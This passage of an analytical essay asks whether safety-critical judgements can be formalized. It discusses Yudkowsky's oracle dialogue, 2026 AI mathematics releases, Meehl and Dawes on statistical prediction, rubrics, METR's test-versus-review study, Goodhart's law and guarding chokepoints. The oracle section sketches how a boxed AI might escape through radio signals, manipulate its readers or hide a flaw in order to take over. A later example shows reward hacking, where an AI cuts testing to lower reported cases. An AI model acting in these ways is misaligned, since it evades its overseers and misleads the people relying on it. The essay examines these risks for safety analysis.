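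The auction shows that some institutional design can be formalized, but it was an unusually favourable case. The engineers knew the interference constraints in advance, the outcome could be measured largely in money and channels, and the institution only had to last about a year. An agency that must respond to pandemics for decades has none of these advantages.

### Why rules leave gaps

Long-lasting institutions face what economists call the problem of incomplete contracts. The parties to a contract cannot foresee everything that might happen, and describing everything they do foresee would cost too much. Just 20 circumstances that may or may not occur can combine in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, ways. Some facts are also impossible to prove to a court, even if both parties know them. For example, a hospital and its cleaning company may both know that the cleaning has become careless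 but have no evidence that a judge would accept.

The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore concluded that it matters a great deal who has the right to decide when a contract doesn't cover a situation. If a machine's owner and its user haven't agreed what to do when a new product requires modifying it, the owner decides, so the user may hesitate to invest in learning how to use it. Constitutions and charters handle gaps similarly, by specifying which court, minister or board will decide.

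Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected that the parties to a contract may not need to describe every circumstance in advance. If they can foresee how much each outcome will be worth to them, then under strong assumptions they can agree on a procedure that makes them reveal the relevant facts later. This weakens the case that gaps in contracts are unavoidable, but the procedures depend on the parties being very rational and not renegotiating afterwards.

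When a board decides a matter its charter leaves open, a program can confirm that enough members were present, that the required majority voted in favor and that the board stayed within its legal powers. These checks prevent some abuses of authority, but a properly constituted board can still make a disastrous decision. Nobody writing the charter can certify the content of that decision, because its subject may not exist yet.

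### Which kind best supports the second premise

Institutional design gives the second premise the least support. Designers have proved general theorems in the field and built a $19.8 billion auction around an exact specification. The parts that are hard to specify are mostly the choice of aims and the decisions that a charter leaves to later officials.

Strategy seems a stronger case because it has difficulties with all three requirements, though many of these difficulties concern inference, such as finding out whether a rival is bluffing. A specification can be exact even if nobody knows whether a plan will meet it. Governments can also write precise safety specifications for parts of a strategy, such as "No missile launch without two authorised codes", which engineers can build into a machine.

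Persuasion supports the premise best. Even a safety specification would need a definition of manipulation, and every existing definition includes harmless influence, misses some manipulation or relies on a judgement that nobody has formalized. But researchers can measure persuasiveness well enough to tell which AI systems and techniques are most effective. The evidence still supports only the weak reading of the premise, because someone may yet find a workable definition, and rules about disclosure and sources could catch some of the worst cases until then.

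## Choosing what to research, and the AI that only proves theorems

The choice of a research problem can have large effects because later researchers build on earlier findings. Governments could order mRNA vaccines in 2020 only because scientists had spent decades on a technique that had yet to produce an approved vaccine.

In mathematics, choosing a problem is easy to separate from working on it. A trusted checker can settle whether a proof is valid, but people still have to decide what to prove. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, used this separation in a thought experiment.

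### From answering questions to a single bit

*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue between Alice, who wants to make an AI safe by restricting it, and Bob, who looks for what could still go wrong. Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on whether its builders can give it that goal and no other, and the goal is hard to formalize. The restriction also has a drawback, because an AI that acts in the world might stop other people from building a dangerous one, while an AI that only answers questions leaves that to its users.

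Alice keeps adding restrictions. The table shows what Bob objects to at each stage.

| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | It may end up with other goals |
| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link | It might influence the radio waves through the currents in its own circuits |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
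| Nobody tells it about humans | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
| It gives answers of only a few bits, and people control the timing | Any answer could steer the world towards a hostile AI |
| It proves theorems that people chose in advance, and a verifier reports only 0 or 1 | The system might be safe, but it is useless |

In the last version, each theorem is a statement in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a system of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all their results. The AI sends its proof to the verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier, so nobody reads the proof.

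Just before this, Alice had wanted to ask the AI which of two policies would better protect the world. That answer also takes only one bit, but nobody can check it. The verifier, by contrast, outputs a 1 only if the AI supplies a valid proof. The AI can still withhold a proof, so a 0 does not show that the theorem is unprovable. If people ask about 20 theorems and the AI can prove 12 of them, it can choose among 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 patterns of answers, none of which contains a false 1.

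### Nobody knows which theorem to ask for

Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Bob asks how the answer would save the world. She says the system could take mathematics further than humans could in two hundred years. He grants that some fields would be decades ahead, but he thinks his own would gain a week or a month. MIRI's researchers have almost never had an exact theorem and needed to know whether it was provable, which is why he says that most of their work is thinking up theorems.

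Alice therefore proposes to let the AI suggest theorems as well. The AI might outline a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors with the same goals. Bob now worries that the AI will hide a flaw in the design that later lets it take over. A valid proof wouldn't protect against a flaw in something the theorem doesn't mention. Alice can choose between a system that seems safe but has no known use and a more useful one that can influence how people build AI.

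Yudkowsky discussed a similar system in 2021 with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo imagined an AI trained only to prove the theorems people gave it, and expected it could far surpass human mathematicians without forming any goals about the outside world. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (2022) collects Yudkowsky's answers. He warned that theorem proving has more in common with other thinking, including manipulating people, than it appears to. Even so, he thought a superhuman prover without goals of its own would plausibly be much easier to build than other powerful AIs. If such a prover could save the world, he said, "it would immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research to pursue".

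In his example, aliens offer a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *c*. A fairly shallow AI that had memorised an enormous number of proof patterns might be enough to produce the proof. Yudkowsky objects that we know of no real theorem whose proof would bring a comparable benefit.

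The most obvious theorem to ask for is that some AI design is safe. One of Yudkowsky's test cases is an AI that has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. He thinks that anyone who could state this as a theorem would already have done more than the work of making the AI safe. The statement would need a world model and a safety specification. Without these, the theorems are easy to prove but uninformative. For example, anyone can prove that if each action on a finite list has a value, at least one action has the highest value, but the proof doesn't help with the hard part, which is finding the values.

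Bob's remark is weak evidence about research in general, because it is one person's account of a small field that was still looking for its basic concepts. Cryptography and the theory of computation have had precisely stated conjectures for decades, which a prover could start on now. His challenge to name a theorem that would avert catastrophe is harder to meet, but hardly any single piece of research would pass that test. Engineers need calculations to keep a country's bridges standing, for example, even though no single calculation is enough to do it.

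### Proofs that earn money

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes a use for the prover. Yudkowsky calls an act pivotal if it prevents a later AI from destroying the world. The plan is to earn $100 billion or more from proofs useful in fields such as finance, materials science and nuclear energy, and to spend the money on an international organisation. The organisation would watch for dangerous AI research, persuade researchers to stop and help enforce international bans. The post puts the annual budgets of the CIA and the National Security Agency at $15 billion and $10 billion, so $100 billion would fund both for four years.

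The first part of this plan could work even with Alice's strictest oracle, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret. Much of the encryption on the internet is secure only if nobody can find the two prime factors of a very large number. In a small example, the smaller prime factor of 91 must lie between 2 and 9. The oracle's owner asks for a proof that 91 has a factor from 2 to 5, and gets 0. The owner then asks for a proof that it has a factor from 6 to 7, and gets 1. Asking for a proof that 6 is a factor returns 0, so the factor is 7, which the owner can confirm by division.

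Each question halves the number of candidates. A key of 2,048 binary digits has a smaller prime factor of at most 1,024 digits, so about 1,024 questions would be enough. The AI would have to be able to find the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. If it could, its owner could read other people's secrets without thinking up an interesting theorem. So Bob is wrong if "useless" means that nobody would pay for the system.

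Money alone does not avert a catastrophe, though. One reader commented that the post contains two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. The post's author agreed, and also accepted that the most likely source of funds might be a very rich backer, who wouldn't have to wait for the AI. The author had spent much less time on the second plan, which depends on diplomacy and on building an organisation that governments would accept. The sceptics call both tasks unformalizable. The reply therefore still leaves a step unformalized, but that step is now choosing a strategy rather than a theorem.

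It also gives up some of the oracle's safety. The post calls for an AI that can find unknown security flaws in software, but knowing only that a flaw exists is of little use. The owner would have to read more of the AI's output, which is the risk Alice's restrictions were meant to remove.

### Many ordinary theorems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that chips, DNA synthesis machines, drones and other equipment should be built to operate only with a proof of safety. This would require a vast number of theorems, most of them dull, rather than a single decisive one.

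Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had proposed a similar idea to Yudkowsky in 2021. Yudkowsky asked what exactly would be proved. Current AI systems consist largely of numbers that nobody can interpret, and a proven limit on rounding errors in those numbers does not show whether the system is trying to harm anyone. Omohundro answered that the theorems should be about behaviour, for instance that a household robot never leaves the premises. He admitted he was not yet sure how to constrain what an AI says.

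This proposal is a better answer to Bob than the money is. Engineers know what they want to prove about the robot, and they can reuse the same statement for every robot of that type. The theorems would also provide some of the protection directly, instead of funding a strategy that provides it. But people, not the prover, would still have to choose which machines need guarding, decide what makes a newly designed molecule "safe for humans", and get manufacturers to cooperate. The proposal avoids the argument only to the extent that guarding a limited set of machines is enough to prevent the catastrophe.

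### Hundreds of theorems at once

Alice's hope of advancing mathematics by centuries sounds less far-fetched after 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's description of ten results by an internal version of its model Astra. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in computing at an existing model's prices. People then used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model also wrote each argument in Lean so that a program could check it.

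In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* (2026), OpenAI said that its model took 88 hours to find the solution and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17.

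On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. About 42 percent of the main results came with a formal version in Lean, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One proof contained a sign error, and two other manuscripts depended on that proof. OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts.

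A trusted checker is very good at catching this kind of mistake. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). But Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that a formal proof does not establish that a result is new or that the question was important.

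The best-known claims in the release concern pure mathematics and the theory of computation. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026) lists proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, and of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Independent mathematicians had not confirmed either claim. Even if both are correct, they do not answer Bob, since neither provides a way to avert a catastrophe. They would show that he was right to expect some fields to advance much faster than others.

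### Who chose the problems

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The problems were part of an evaluation that the company had expanded because its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026). A problem can be good for measuring an AI even if nobody needs its answer. Partly for this reason, a group of mathematicians set up a separate test, First Proof. Scientific American describes it as a response to AI companies' habit of using advanced mathematics as a benchmark whether or not mathematicians care about the problems.

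Competition influenced the choice too. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing to run its model on the million-dollar problems only after hearing that its rival Anthropic had solved at least one. Even a flawless proof from the model would not show that this was the best use of the computing power.

Experts then had to sort the output. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts from his specialism. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal verification in Lean. This is a small sample judged by one specialist, and other mathematicians were more enthusiastic. But Buzzard could not have used Lean proofs to identify the seven relevant manuscripts.

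People may not have chosen all the problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because these were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested the model was posing problems itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae. The company also withheld its prompts, which might have shown who chose the problems, although an advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose them, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* (2026) notes.

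If the mathematicians are right, the model was already doing the part of the work that Bob considered most important. That would count against the idea that only humans can think up good theorems, but it would not make the choice of what to prove formalizable. Lean could check the model's answers but not its reasons for asking the questions. Letting a model choose its own questions is probably harmless in number theory, but Bob didn't want Alice to allow it when the questions are about how to build the next AI.

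### Choosing research inside an AI company

AI companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI labour for every human workday.

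According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company sorted the AI agents' output by phase of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, while technical help and the monitoring of experiments grew noticeably afterwards. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

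This division of labour is what a sceptic would expect, but the figures can't show how much influence the agents have. OpenAI measured the amount of text, and important decisions can be short. One sentence is enough for a researcher to abandon a year of work, or for an agent to recommend it. Agents also help analyse experiments, so they affect what people know when setting priorities.

OpenAI's success rates have a similar limit. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and the company counted only tasks whose true outcome it could determine. Success rates generally rose between January and July, although people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. The outcome of a choice between two research programmes is rarely known within seven months, so this method would leave out most such choices.

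As agents take over the rest of the work, choosing becomes a larger part of what remains. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. Suppose that choosing what to do takes 10 percent of the time in a project, and AI makes the other 90 percent ten times as fast. The project then takes

10 + 90/10 = 19 percent

of the original time. It runs about five times as fast, and choosing now accounts for 10/19, or 53 percent, of the work. Even if everything else became instantaneous, the project could run at most ten times as fast. Companies therefore have a growing incentive to hand over the choosing as well, whether or not anyone can certify it.

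In August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required researchers to run it only in environments with higher security. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent, and increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. A program can enforce a rule about where a model runs, but researchers still had to decide what to do with the computing power the rule had freed.

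### Impossible to specify, or slow to score

Researchers use the word "taste" for the ability to pick problems that turn out to be worth solving. Taste is hard to formalize partly just because the results of a choice come years later. A funding body could define success as "within five years, at least ten papers by other groups use the result". That condition is precise, but nobody can check whether a project meets it at the time they choose the project.

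Delay also makes taste hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose that half of all research projects meet the condition, and that a researcher with good taste picks successful ones 60 percent of the time. After *n* choices, the typical random error in the measured success rate is about 0.5/√*n*. For the difference of 0.1 to be twice as large as this error,

*n* = (2 × 0.5 / 0.1)² = 100.

Someone who chooses four projects a year would need 25 years to make a hundred choices, and another five to see the last result. An AI could make a hundred choices in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to carry out the projects and wait five years for the results. Testing the AI on old proposals would be quicker, but its training data may include their outcomes.

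The wait can be shorter in mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often a given distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) says that the disproof has already inspired further work. This is the company's assessment of its own result, but outsiders can check whether later papers use it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model could not solve, which number in the thousands according to Infobae. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how many promising-looking questions led nowhere.

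Some of the difficulty would remain even if the results arrived immediately, because mathematicians disagree about what their research is for. Hindustan Times reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of the subject. Someone who mainly wants to know which statements are true can welcome a correct proof that nobody understands, but someone who wants new methods and a deeper understanding may get little from it. A count of later papers favours one of these aims without settling which is right, and researchers who know about the count can raise it by citing one another.

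Mathematical taste seems hard to formalize partly because it takes a long time to find out whether a choice was good, and partly because mathematicians disagree about what they should aim for. Neither reason shows that taste can't be formalized in principle. An AI could also learn to imitate experts' choices without anyone having written down what makes those choices good.

Research meant to prevent a catastrophe is harder to evaluate. A funder might have to choose between studying how AI systems represent their goals and building better barriers around those systems. If no catastrophe happens, it may be impossible to tell which project deserved the credit, or whether the danger was ever real. If one does happen, the funder learns too late. Smaller accidents and experiments can provide some evidence earlier, but someone has to judge how much they reveal about a disaster that has never occurred.

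## Whether judgement can be turned into something checkable

Procedures now handle many decisions that once needed an experienced person, so decisions that are hard to specify today may not stay that way for long. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Herbert Simon called a decision programmed if an organisation has a definite procedure for it, as with restocking, and nonprogrammed if people have to treat each case as new. He thought computers would turn more and more nonprogrammed decisions into programmed ones.

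Simon had been bolder in a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell. According to Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines that Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), they said that computers could already think, learn and create, and would handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future". They expected extreme changes within about ten years, but the changes took much longer. *The Impact of Computers on Management*, a collection from the 1960s, reports that computers had changed many routine lower-level jobs but had hardly affected the work of top managers.

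Simon was also predicting automation, and a program can be good at a task even if nobody can certify its outputs. He hoped to automate nonprogrammed decisions with heuristic programs, which make good guesses that are sometimes wrong. Such a program, or a language model today, could recommend a merger even if nobody had specified what a good merger is.

### Formulas against experts

Psychology offers better evidence that people can make judgement explicit. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book that compared two ways of making predictions from the same information about a person, such as test scores and an interviewer's ratings. In the clinical method, an expert considers the information and forms an impression, while in the statistical method an equation combines it. The studies Meehl reviewed favoured the equation.

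Later comparisons mostly had the same result. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies and found that the equation almost always did at least as well as the expert. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a statistical summary of such studies on health and behaviour, found that equations were about 10 percent more accurate on average and substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Experts did better in no more than 5 percent, according to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Roughly half of the studies therefore showed no large difference, but an equation is much cheaper than an expert.

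The equation doesn't even have to be a good one. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared experts' predictions with those from equations that gave every variable the same weight. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The last column gives the results for weights that researchers fitted to some of the cases and tested on others.

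| What the judges predicted | Cases | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic | 861 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students (judges from Illinois) | 90 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 90 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 111 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

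The 0.19 is unreliable because Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison. But equal weights predicted better than the average judge in every row.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded features of the biopsies and then rated the overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but an equation that used the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

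### Adding up two applicants

Dawes gives the example of two applicants to graduate school. The first has 750 points on an entrance exam and a grade average of 3.3, and the second has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would put the first applicant ahead by 753.3 to 683.7, but only because exam scores are bigger numbers than grades. The school should first measure how far each figure is from the average, in standard deviations, a unit for how widely applicants usually differ. Suppose the average exam score is 650 with a standard deviation of 50, and the average grade is 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The totals are then

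(750 − 650)/50 + (3.3 − 3.5)/0.2 = 2 − 1 = 1

for the first applicant and

(680 − 650)/50 + (3.7 − 3.5)/0.2 = 0.6 + 1 = 1.6

for the second, who ranks higher.

If a school selects students by a statistical rule, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. Aegisdottir (2006) lists this as an advantage of the statistical method, because a clinical impression is harder to specify and reproduce. A trusted checker could certify that the school had followed its rule, but not that it had found the best students. Even a correlation of 0.48 between the rule's scores and how students turn out accounts for only 23 percent (0.48²) of the variation in outcomes.

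The exact weights matter less than one might expect. If one school counts the exam double and another counts grades double, their totals still correlate at 0.8, even when exam scores and grades are unrelated. This can help people who agree on which factors matter but disagree on how much weight to give each.

Dawes describes such a case from Denver. In 1974 the police wanted a new bullet because, they said, the old one too often failed to stop a person from firing back. Civil liberties groups and others objected that the replacement would cause worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers which effects they cared about, and the policymakers named stopping power, serious injury and harm to bystanders. The researchers then asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those effects. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each effect should count, so the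 researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the old one and less risk of injury, and the city council accepted it.

This is an impressive result for a public dispute about values, but equal weights were not neutral. The ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so harm counted about twice as much as stopping power. If the policymakers had listed harm as a single item, the same method might have chosen a different bullet.

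### Decisions without a record

All this evidence comes from fields with many similar cases and recorded outcomes. Dawes says that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per variable before they do better than equal ones. Fitted weights did better in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 cases per score, while equal weights did better in the Illinois study, which had 90 students and ten variables, or nine cases per variable. By this standard, a government that wanted to fit weights to five considerations about closing its borders would need 75 to 100 earlier closures with known results. It could borrow cases from other countries, but an island's experience with one virus may be a poor guide to how a landlocked country would fare with another.

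A decision can have high stakes and still be formalizable. The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to use a simple formula instead. Bankruptcy, for example, is serious but common enough to study. In one experiment that Dawes cites, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and on average 74 percent of their predictions were correct. Predictions based only on each firm's ratio of assets to liabilities were 80 percent correct.

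Equal weights need no past cases, and Dawes recommended them even where nobody can measure the outcome. He would have liked to admit students who would later achieve "professional self-actualization", though he had no precise definition of it and thought nobody could assess it until at least 20 years after the doctorate. He still thought it safe to assume that intelligence and past achievement would help. When critics suggested that experts might do better at predicting such distant outcomes, Dawes replied that in 25 years they had not produced an example.

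That is a fair answer about graduate school, where the direction of each effect is fairly obvious. In strategy, experts often disagree about the direction. A show of force may make a rival back down or fight, and a formula that gives this effect the wrong sign will be wrong even if it combines its inputs well. Such a formula also only ranks the options it is given. The admissions committee could not have used it to come up with the idea of raising the stipend to attract better applicants, and in strategy the best option may be one nobody has listed.

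### Rubrics, specifications and side conditions

AI developers and researchers have three ways to make more of such decisions checkable without waiting for a hundred cases.

One is to score the output with a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth a number of points. Developers use rubrics to train language models on tasks that have no single right answer. An expert writes the criteria, a second model judges whether an output meets each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If criterion *i* is worth *w*<sub>*i*</sub> points, and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 when the output meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

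Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*c*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>.

A rubric for a memo on closing the border might give 3 points for an estimate of deaths with and without the closure, 3 for naming the biggest uncertainty, 2 for citing the legal power and 2 for saying when the border would reopen. A memo that meets every criterion except the last scores 8/10.

As in Dawes's method, people choose what to look for and a sum combines the results. But Dawes could compare his totals with grades or diagnoses, and nobody has a similar record for border memos. The score shows only that a model judged the memo to contain certain things. The model can make mistakes, and a memo that contains everything on the list can still recommend the wrong decision.

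AI can also help people write specifications. Suppose a health ministry wants its hospitals never to be too full. An AI proposes two versions, that average occupancy over the month stays below 90 percent, and that occupancy stays below 90 percent every day. It then looks for a month in which the two disagree, such as 25 days at 80 percent and five days at 110 percent. The average is

(25 × 80 + 5 × 110) / 30 = 85 percent,

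so the month passes the first version and fails the second. Officials who see this example will probably realise that they meant the second. A program can confirm that the two versions really differ, but both may still be wrong. They count beds, for instance, and would accept a hospital that has beds but no nurses.

Omissions like this are hard for an AI to fix, because the reasons behind a design often exist only in people's heads. Shaw mentions several papers from a 2026 conference that used AI to work out the architecture of software from its code. The AI systems largely succeeded in identifying the parts and how they depended on one another, but largely failed to recover the abstractions that led the designers to choose those parts.

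The third method is to prove side conditions and leave the main choice to people. A program can verify that a pandemic plan stays within budget, uses only powers listed in the statute, and does not close an airport it relies on for vaccine deliveries. A program could check similarly limited conditions in the sub-tasks of foreign policy. It could also check whether one option is inferior to another. In the Denver dispute, all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet when judged on both stopping power and harm. A program could have eliminated those bullets without assigning weights to the two criteria, and the council could have argued about the remaining eight.

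This is the only one of the three methods that produces a real proof. But an AI with bad aims could recommend the worst plan that meets every condition, and the checker would accept it.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

Software is a useful example of how far a check can fall short of its purpose, because programmers have been writing automatic tests for decades. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared such tests with human review. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed all of the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's reviewers then read 15 of the submissions and found that the projects could not use any of them without substantial extra work.

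Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar conventions, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a submission that passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. The agent had not seen the tests, so it couldn't have written code merely to pass them.

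The sample is tiny, and the reviewers had not written the original code. METR also chose a basic setup for the agent and two projects with unusually high standards. Models have improved a lot since early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what agents can do now. It is better evidence that a test score can overstate how useful the work is. METR's best-known measure, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, has the same weakness. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR itself lists automatic scoring among the ways its tasks differ from real work.

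Part of the gap would be easy to close, because programs can already check formatting and the projects could add that check to their tests. It is much harder to test whether documentation is clear or whether code will be easy to change in three years. METR saw the agent make some progress on these softer goals and left open whether training could close the gap. The maintainers at least had code to read and knew what good code in their project looked like, whereas a minister who receives a strategy memo with a high rubric score may have to wait years to find out what the rubric missed.

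### When the measure becomes the target

A gap between the measure and the aim gets worse when people or AI systems start to pursue the measure. This is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s.

Some disappointment follows from selection alone. Suppose a school's total has a correlation of 0.48 with later success, and an applicant scores two standard deviations above the average. In a simple linear model, that applicant's expected success is only

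0.48 × 2 = 0.96

standard deviations above average. The applicant will probably do worse than the score suggests, because high scores are partly luck, but choosing by score is still better than choosing at random.

The damage is greater when the people being scored can respond. Suppose an hour of study raises a student's ability and exam score by one point each, while an hour of coaching in exam tricks raises only the score, by three points. A student who has ten hours to prepare and wants to be admitted will spend them all on tricks, gaining 30 points on the exam but no ability. If some applicants can afford coaching and others can't, the exam also becomes worse at distinguishing applicants by ability.

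Even a measure that predicts very well can be a bad target. Dawes predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Only two of 30 happy couples argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) advises asking couples how happy they are before they count, because the count may provoke a crisis. One woman in a later study decided to divorce after seeing her figures. A couple who tried to improve their score by never arguing might stop talking about their problems.

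AI systems can pursue a measure much harder than people do. METR warns that optimizing models for automatic scores may encourage reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Suppose a country has 10,000 infections a week and its tests detect 20 percent of them, so the government reports 2,000 cases. If the government asks an AI for the plan that most reduces reported cases, the AI could recommend halving the number of tests. Reported cases would fall to about 1,000 without any drop in infections, and a checker could certify that the plan had met its target.

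A substitute does little harm when the thing it measures can't respond to it. Tumours and bullets, for example, don't change when an equation is used to assess them. A substitute is also fairly safe as a limit, because a plan already within budget gains nothing from being cheaper, although officials may try to push costs into the following year. It is safer, too, when people use it only to narrow the field. Dawes knew of four universities that used an admissions formula, all for a first screening, after which people made the final selection. He thought this was a mistake because the evidence suggested that the formula would have chosen better. He was probably right where applicants can't do much to manipulate their scores, but where they can, it may be worth losing some accuracy to keep a person who can notice that something is wrong.

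A score meant to stand in for a decision ends up replacing it when an AI optimizes the score, nobody measures the real aim, and the people in charge act on the score. If ministers adopt whichever border plan scores highest, the expert who wrote the rubric has in effect decided whether the border closes, perhaps months earlier and without knowing which virus would be spreading. The ministers may not notice, since people tend to stop seeing something as a decision once a procedure handles it.

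## Whether guarding a few necessary steps would be enough

The main reply to the argument is that people can be safe from a bad decision without certifying it. Perhaps nobody can specify the strategy behind a plan to kill millions of people, or the persuasion that wins helpers for it. But carrying out the plan probably requires a machine to do something precise at some point, such as open a valve or run a program, and engineers can guard that machine.

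### Routes, steps and cuts

Graph theory, the mathematics of networks, makes the reply exact. Each step that could contribute to a catastrophe is a point, with arrows to the steps that can follow it. A route to the catastrophe is a path along the arrows. A set of steps is a cut if every such path includes at least one of them. If guards reliably block every step in a cut, no route to the catastrophe remains, however the attackers make their decisions.

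Suppose attackers want to flood the valley below a dam. They can hack into the control network or bribe an operator, but either way they have to send the gate controller a command to open the floodgates. Or they can fly explosives to the dam by drone. The gate controller and the drones' flight software together form a cut, because each of these routes passes through one or the other. The controller blocks any command that would release more water than the river can carry, regardless of who sent it or why. The gate controller is a chokepoint, a step that every route to a catastrophe, or every route of one kind, has to use.

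Karl Menger proved in 1927 that the fewest guards needed to block every route equals the largest number of routes that have no step in common. At the dam, the bribery route and the drone route share no step, so one guard isn't enough, but two are. If 50 routes to a catastrophe had no step in common, people would need at least 50 guards.

Menger's theorem treats every step as blockable. In reality, engineers can guard only some steps, so they can block every route only if each route includes at least one of those steps. The reply depends on this condition being met.

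### A barrier at each stage of an attack

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that wants to release a deadly virus over a crowded area, and propose a barrier at each stage of the attack.

| What the attackers do | Proposed barrier |
|---|---|
| Use an AI to design the virus and plan its manufacture | The AI produces only designs that are provably safe for humans |
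| Run the AI on powerful chips | Chips run only certified programs, and factories sell only chips that check for this |
| Hire a laboratory to make the DNA and put it into a protein shell | DNA synthesis machines work only with a proof of safety |
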